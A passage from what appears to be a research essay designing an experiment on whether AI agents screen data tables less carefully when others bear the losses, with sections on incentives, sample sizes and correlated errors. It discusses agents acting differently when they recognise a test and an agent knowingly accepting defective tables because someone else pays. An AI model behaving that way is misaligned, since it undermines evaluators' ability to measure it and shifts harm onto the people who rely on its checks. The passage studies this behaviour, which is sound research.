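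The liability sentence and the instruction should therefore always appear in the same places. Cells that lack one of them should have a neutral sentence instead, for example that the archive stores tables scoring 67 or more in a separate folder. Otherwise, the effect of mentioning a cutoff could be mistaken for the effect of the liability or the instruction. The size of each jump will depend on how forcefully the researcher words the instruction and how large the losses are, so the design can show whether liability matters on its own, but not whether it generally matters more or less than instructions.

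### What an agent can lose

A lender loses money when it keeps a bad loan, but most current AI agents have no money to lose, so the researcher has to find something that works as a loss and show that the agent responds to it. The easiest option is to state a payoff in the prompt, as in the example above, but the evidence that such payoffs work is mixed.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. The promise had no detectable effect on accuracy. But on four of the tasks, the models already averaged 90 percent or more without it, which left little room for improvement. An agent can also put in less effort without becoming less accurate, so this is only modest evidence that promised money has no effect on effort.

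Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a better control. They asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. They then offered to fund an outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who could not see the offer preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

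A direct appeal for more effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the offers did not fail because the models were unable to do better or because the judges could not tell. But both versions of the offer promised a benefit to others if the model did well, and neither involved a loss to the model. The result is a reason not to assume that a stated incentive works, though it doesn't prove that none does.

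Malenfant's game is closer to the proposed test, and most of the models in it did respond to the stated payoffs. The two that kept checking when it left them worse off understood the payoffs as well as the others did. Testing whether an agent understands its liability is therefore necessary but not enough.

Before comparing the arms, the researcher can test in two more ways whether the checking rate responds. The first is to instruct the agent to check every table, which should raise the logged rate and show that the log can register a change. The second is to make the agent bear every loss and raise the deduction for each check from zero to 10 points, twice the value of the check. If the agent still checks at the same rate, losing points does not influence it. Equal checking rates at 95 and 5 percent liability would then show that this agent ignores points, but not how it would behave with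 something real at stake.

Training can make a payoff influence behavior more strongly, because reinforcement learning makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely. A researcher could train some copies of a model with nearly all of the losses deducted from their reward and others with almost none deducted, then test both groups on new tables. The number of trained copies matters more than the number of tables, since a thousand tables judged by three copies would still provide only three observations of what the training does. The same scoring rule can also lead to different behavior. In Malenfant's game, one rule produced all three sets of Claude Opus 4.8's rewritten instructions, yet they split between checking and not checking, and Nemotron-3 Ultra's split the same way.

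Computation is the other candidate, since agents use it up in any case. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* derives how many tokens an agent should spend if it pays for them and receives a share of the value of its output:

tokens = (1/k) × ln(share ÷ threshold)

Here k measures how quickly extra tokens stop improving the work. The threshold is the price of a token divided by k and by the best quality the model can reach. An agent whose share is at or below the threshold uses no tokens. Above the threshold, the quality of the work, as a fraction of the best attainable, is 1 − threshold/share. If the threshold is 10 percent, an agent with a 5 percent share makes no effort, and quality is 50 percent of the best attainable at a share of 20 percent, 80 percent at 50, and about 89 percent at 95.

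Most of the change in effort comes just above the threshold, so a test that compared only shares of 50 and 95 percent could find little difference even in an agent that responded perfectly. Adding arms at 10, 20 and 50 percent would show whether effort rises along the predicted curve. The paper's simulations came close to its predictions, but they used simple learning algorithms to choose the models and token budgets, so they do not show that a language model would economize in the same way.

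To make losses matter to the agent, the researcher could give it a limited number of tokens and deduct some for each loss it bears. The researcher could make these deductions after the test, from the tokens available for another task the agent must complete. If the deductions came during the test, an agent that bore more losses would have fewer tokens left for later checks and would check less, whatever its incentives.

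The timing of losses should also be the same in every arm. Keys and colleagues argued that loans above 620 sold sooner as well as more often. If the arms differed in timing too, either the timing or the ability to pass on risk could explain any result.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt typical of ordinary use, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about the difference, but not that the models act on it.

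If an agent checks everything because it suspects a test, its checking rate will be near 100 percent in both arms, and any decline in screening that occurs in ordinary work will not show up in the test. An agent given a neat list of payoffs may instead mistake the test for a puzzle about self-interest and skip checks it would make on a real job. Using the same tables in both arms does not remove either problem, because the agent's suspicion can change how it responds to the liability.

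To make the test realistic, the researcher can build the tables from records of real work and state the liability as an ordinary contract would. A second version that is obviously an experiment would show whether the estimate depends on realism. If checking falls by 10 points in the realistic version but not at all in the obvious one, the agent's awareness of being tested is probably hiding the effect. Defects in half of all cases also suggest a test, but if defects are rarer, the researcher needs more cases to measure the effect.

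### What repeated runs can and cannot add

A thousand runs of one agent are not a thousand independent judgments. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in answers to questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, the correlation over the questions was between 0.73 and 0.91 for two answers from the same model, and between 0.37 and 0.60 for answers from two different models.

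Almost all of this dependence came from the questions. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the correlation between its answers was between −0.01 and 0.03. Copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions, but their remaining errors on a given question are practically independent. Running more copies gives a more precise estimate of how the model handles a particular table, but estimating how it handles tables in general requires more tables.

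The same finding is a reason to put every table through both arms. A table that is hard for one copy is hard for the other, so its difficulty largely cancels out in the comparison. Researchers should also test several models, since the three that Shehata and Li studied differed so much in how they responded to their peers.

### How many tables the test needs

A standard formula gives the number of independent cases per arm:

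n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates in the two arms are p₁ and p₂. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, at 80 percent. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, automates the calculation.

| Difference to detect | Independent cases per arm | Cases per arm in groups of 50, correlation 0.05 |
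|---|---|---|
| Missed defects, 5 against 6 percent | 8,150 | 28,100 |
| Checking rate, 90 against 85 percent | 680 | 2,350 |
| Checking rate, 90 against 80 percent | 200 | 680 |

The top and bottom rows can describe the same change in behavior. In the earlier example, the agent missed 4 percent of defects when it checked and 14 percent when it didn't. If it goes from checking 90 percent of tables to checking 80 percent, its overall miss rate rises from 5 to 6 percent. A researcher who logs the checks can detect this change with about 200 tables per arm, while one who counts only failures needs about forty times as many.

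The figure of 8,150 counts only defective tables, since an agent cannot miss a defect in a sound one. Each arm needs 16,300 tables if half are defective and 81,500 if a tenth are. Using defects that only the check can reveal would raise the miss rate when the agent skips the check, making failures easier to count. But the test would then exaggerate how much failures would rise in ordinary work, where a first reading catches many defects.

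The last column applies when one copy of the agent works through 50 tables in a single run, with the same liability throughout. A habit it forms on the first few tables may carry over to the rest, so the 50 results contain less information than results from 50 separate runs. The number of cases needed grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45. Ignoring such grouping is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

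A correlation of 0.05 may also be too low. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit computer code, repeated each task 13 times. Its results imply within-task correlations from about 0.12 to 0.95, depending on the model and the outcome. At 0.12, groups of 50 would raise the number of cases from 8,150 to about 56,000. Using a fresh copy of the agent for each table removes the carry-over, but a researcher who wants to know whether habits build up over a long job will need the groups.

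Comparing the agent's judgments of the same tables in both arms can reduce these numbers, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests that put the same questions to two models. Suppose the agent misses 4 percent of defects in both arms, another 2 percent only when it passes the risk on, and another 1 percent only when it bears the loss. The miss rates are again 6 and 5 percent, but about 2,350 defective tables, each judged in both arms, would be enough. The reduction depends on how consistently the agent judges a table, so the researcher should measure that in a small pilot first.

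The test with four cells needs more cases because it compares one jump with another. Suppose the checking rate falls from 90 to 80 percent at the line when only the liability changes there, and stays at 90 percent when nothing changes. Detecting that difference takes about 340 independent cases at each of the two scores in each of those two cells. Using the same number in all four cells takes about 2,700 cases in total.

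### Results for and against screening decay

The clearest evidence for screening decay would be an agent that checks less and misses more defects when it can pass the risk on. Checking should fall when only the liability changes at the line, and the fall should be largest between liabilities on opposite sides of the break-even point. It should disappear when checking is free, since even an agent with a small stake then has no reason to skip a check. If the same pattern appeared in several models and in the more realistic version of the test, it would be hard to attribute it to one model's quirks or to the models suspecting a test.

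Checking could also fall without any rise in missed defects if the agent drops checks that would have found nothing. Keys and colleagues could not tell how much mortgage screening would have been best, but here the researcher can, because the experiment sets how many points a check uses and how many a loss takes away. In the example, each skipped check saves 2 points but loses somebody an average of 5, so skipping is wasteful. If a check used 6 points, the agent would be right to skip it whoever bore the loss.

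If missed defects rise while checking stays the same, the log can show why. The agent may have opened the report but compared fewer figures, which is still a drop in effort. Or it may have found the defect and accepted the table anyway, knowing that somebody else would probably bear the loss. That is more like knowingly selling a bad loan than like careless screening, and more checking would not fix it.

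A jump that appears with the instruction but not with the liability alone would count against screening decay. So would an agent that responded to the price of a check but checked equally often at every liability. The researcher needs to decide in advance how close the rates must be to count as equal. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets such bounds beforehand and also compares two samples of the same model under identical conditions, where any difference must be noise.

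If the true checking rate is 90 percent in both arms, it takes about 1,700 independent cases per arm to show that the rates differ by less than 3 points. A test with 200 cases per arm can detect a 10-point fall, but it is far too small to show that the rates are that close. Publishing the tables, prompts and code would let others repeat the analysis. Bubb and Kaufman could not do this for some of the estimates they disputed.

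One link cannot show how often defects would get through a long chain. Suppose two agents each miss 5 percent of defects. If their misses were independent, only 0.25 percent of defects would get past both. If the misses had a correlation r, the share would be

0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

If two agents each miss 5 percent of defects and their misses are as correlated as two answers from one model, at 0.73 to 0.91, both would miss between 3.7 and 4.6 percent. A second copy would therefore catch few of the defects that the first one missed. With two different models, both would miss between 2.0 and 3.1 percent. These figures only suggest the scale of the problem, because the correlations come from numerical estimates by small models, not from missed defects. Using agents from different companies may not solve it, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate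 models made highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed.

Agents in a chain can also respond to one another, which the frozen link prevents. An agent may check less because it expects a later one to check again, or more because it distrusts an earlier one. Shehata and Li found that false answers did more damage when they supposedly came from models of the agent's own family than when they came from a mixture. A second experiment could put two live agents in a row and vary each one's liability separately, to show whether the second agent makes up for the first one's missing checks or skips the same ones.
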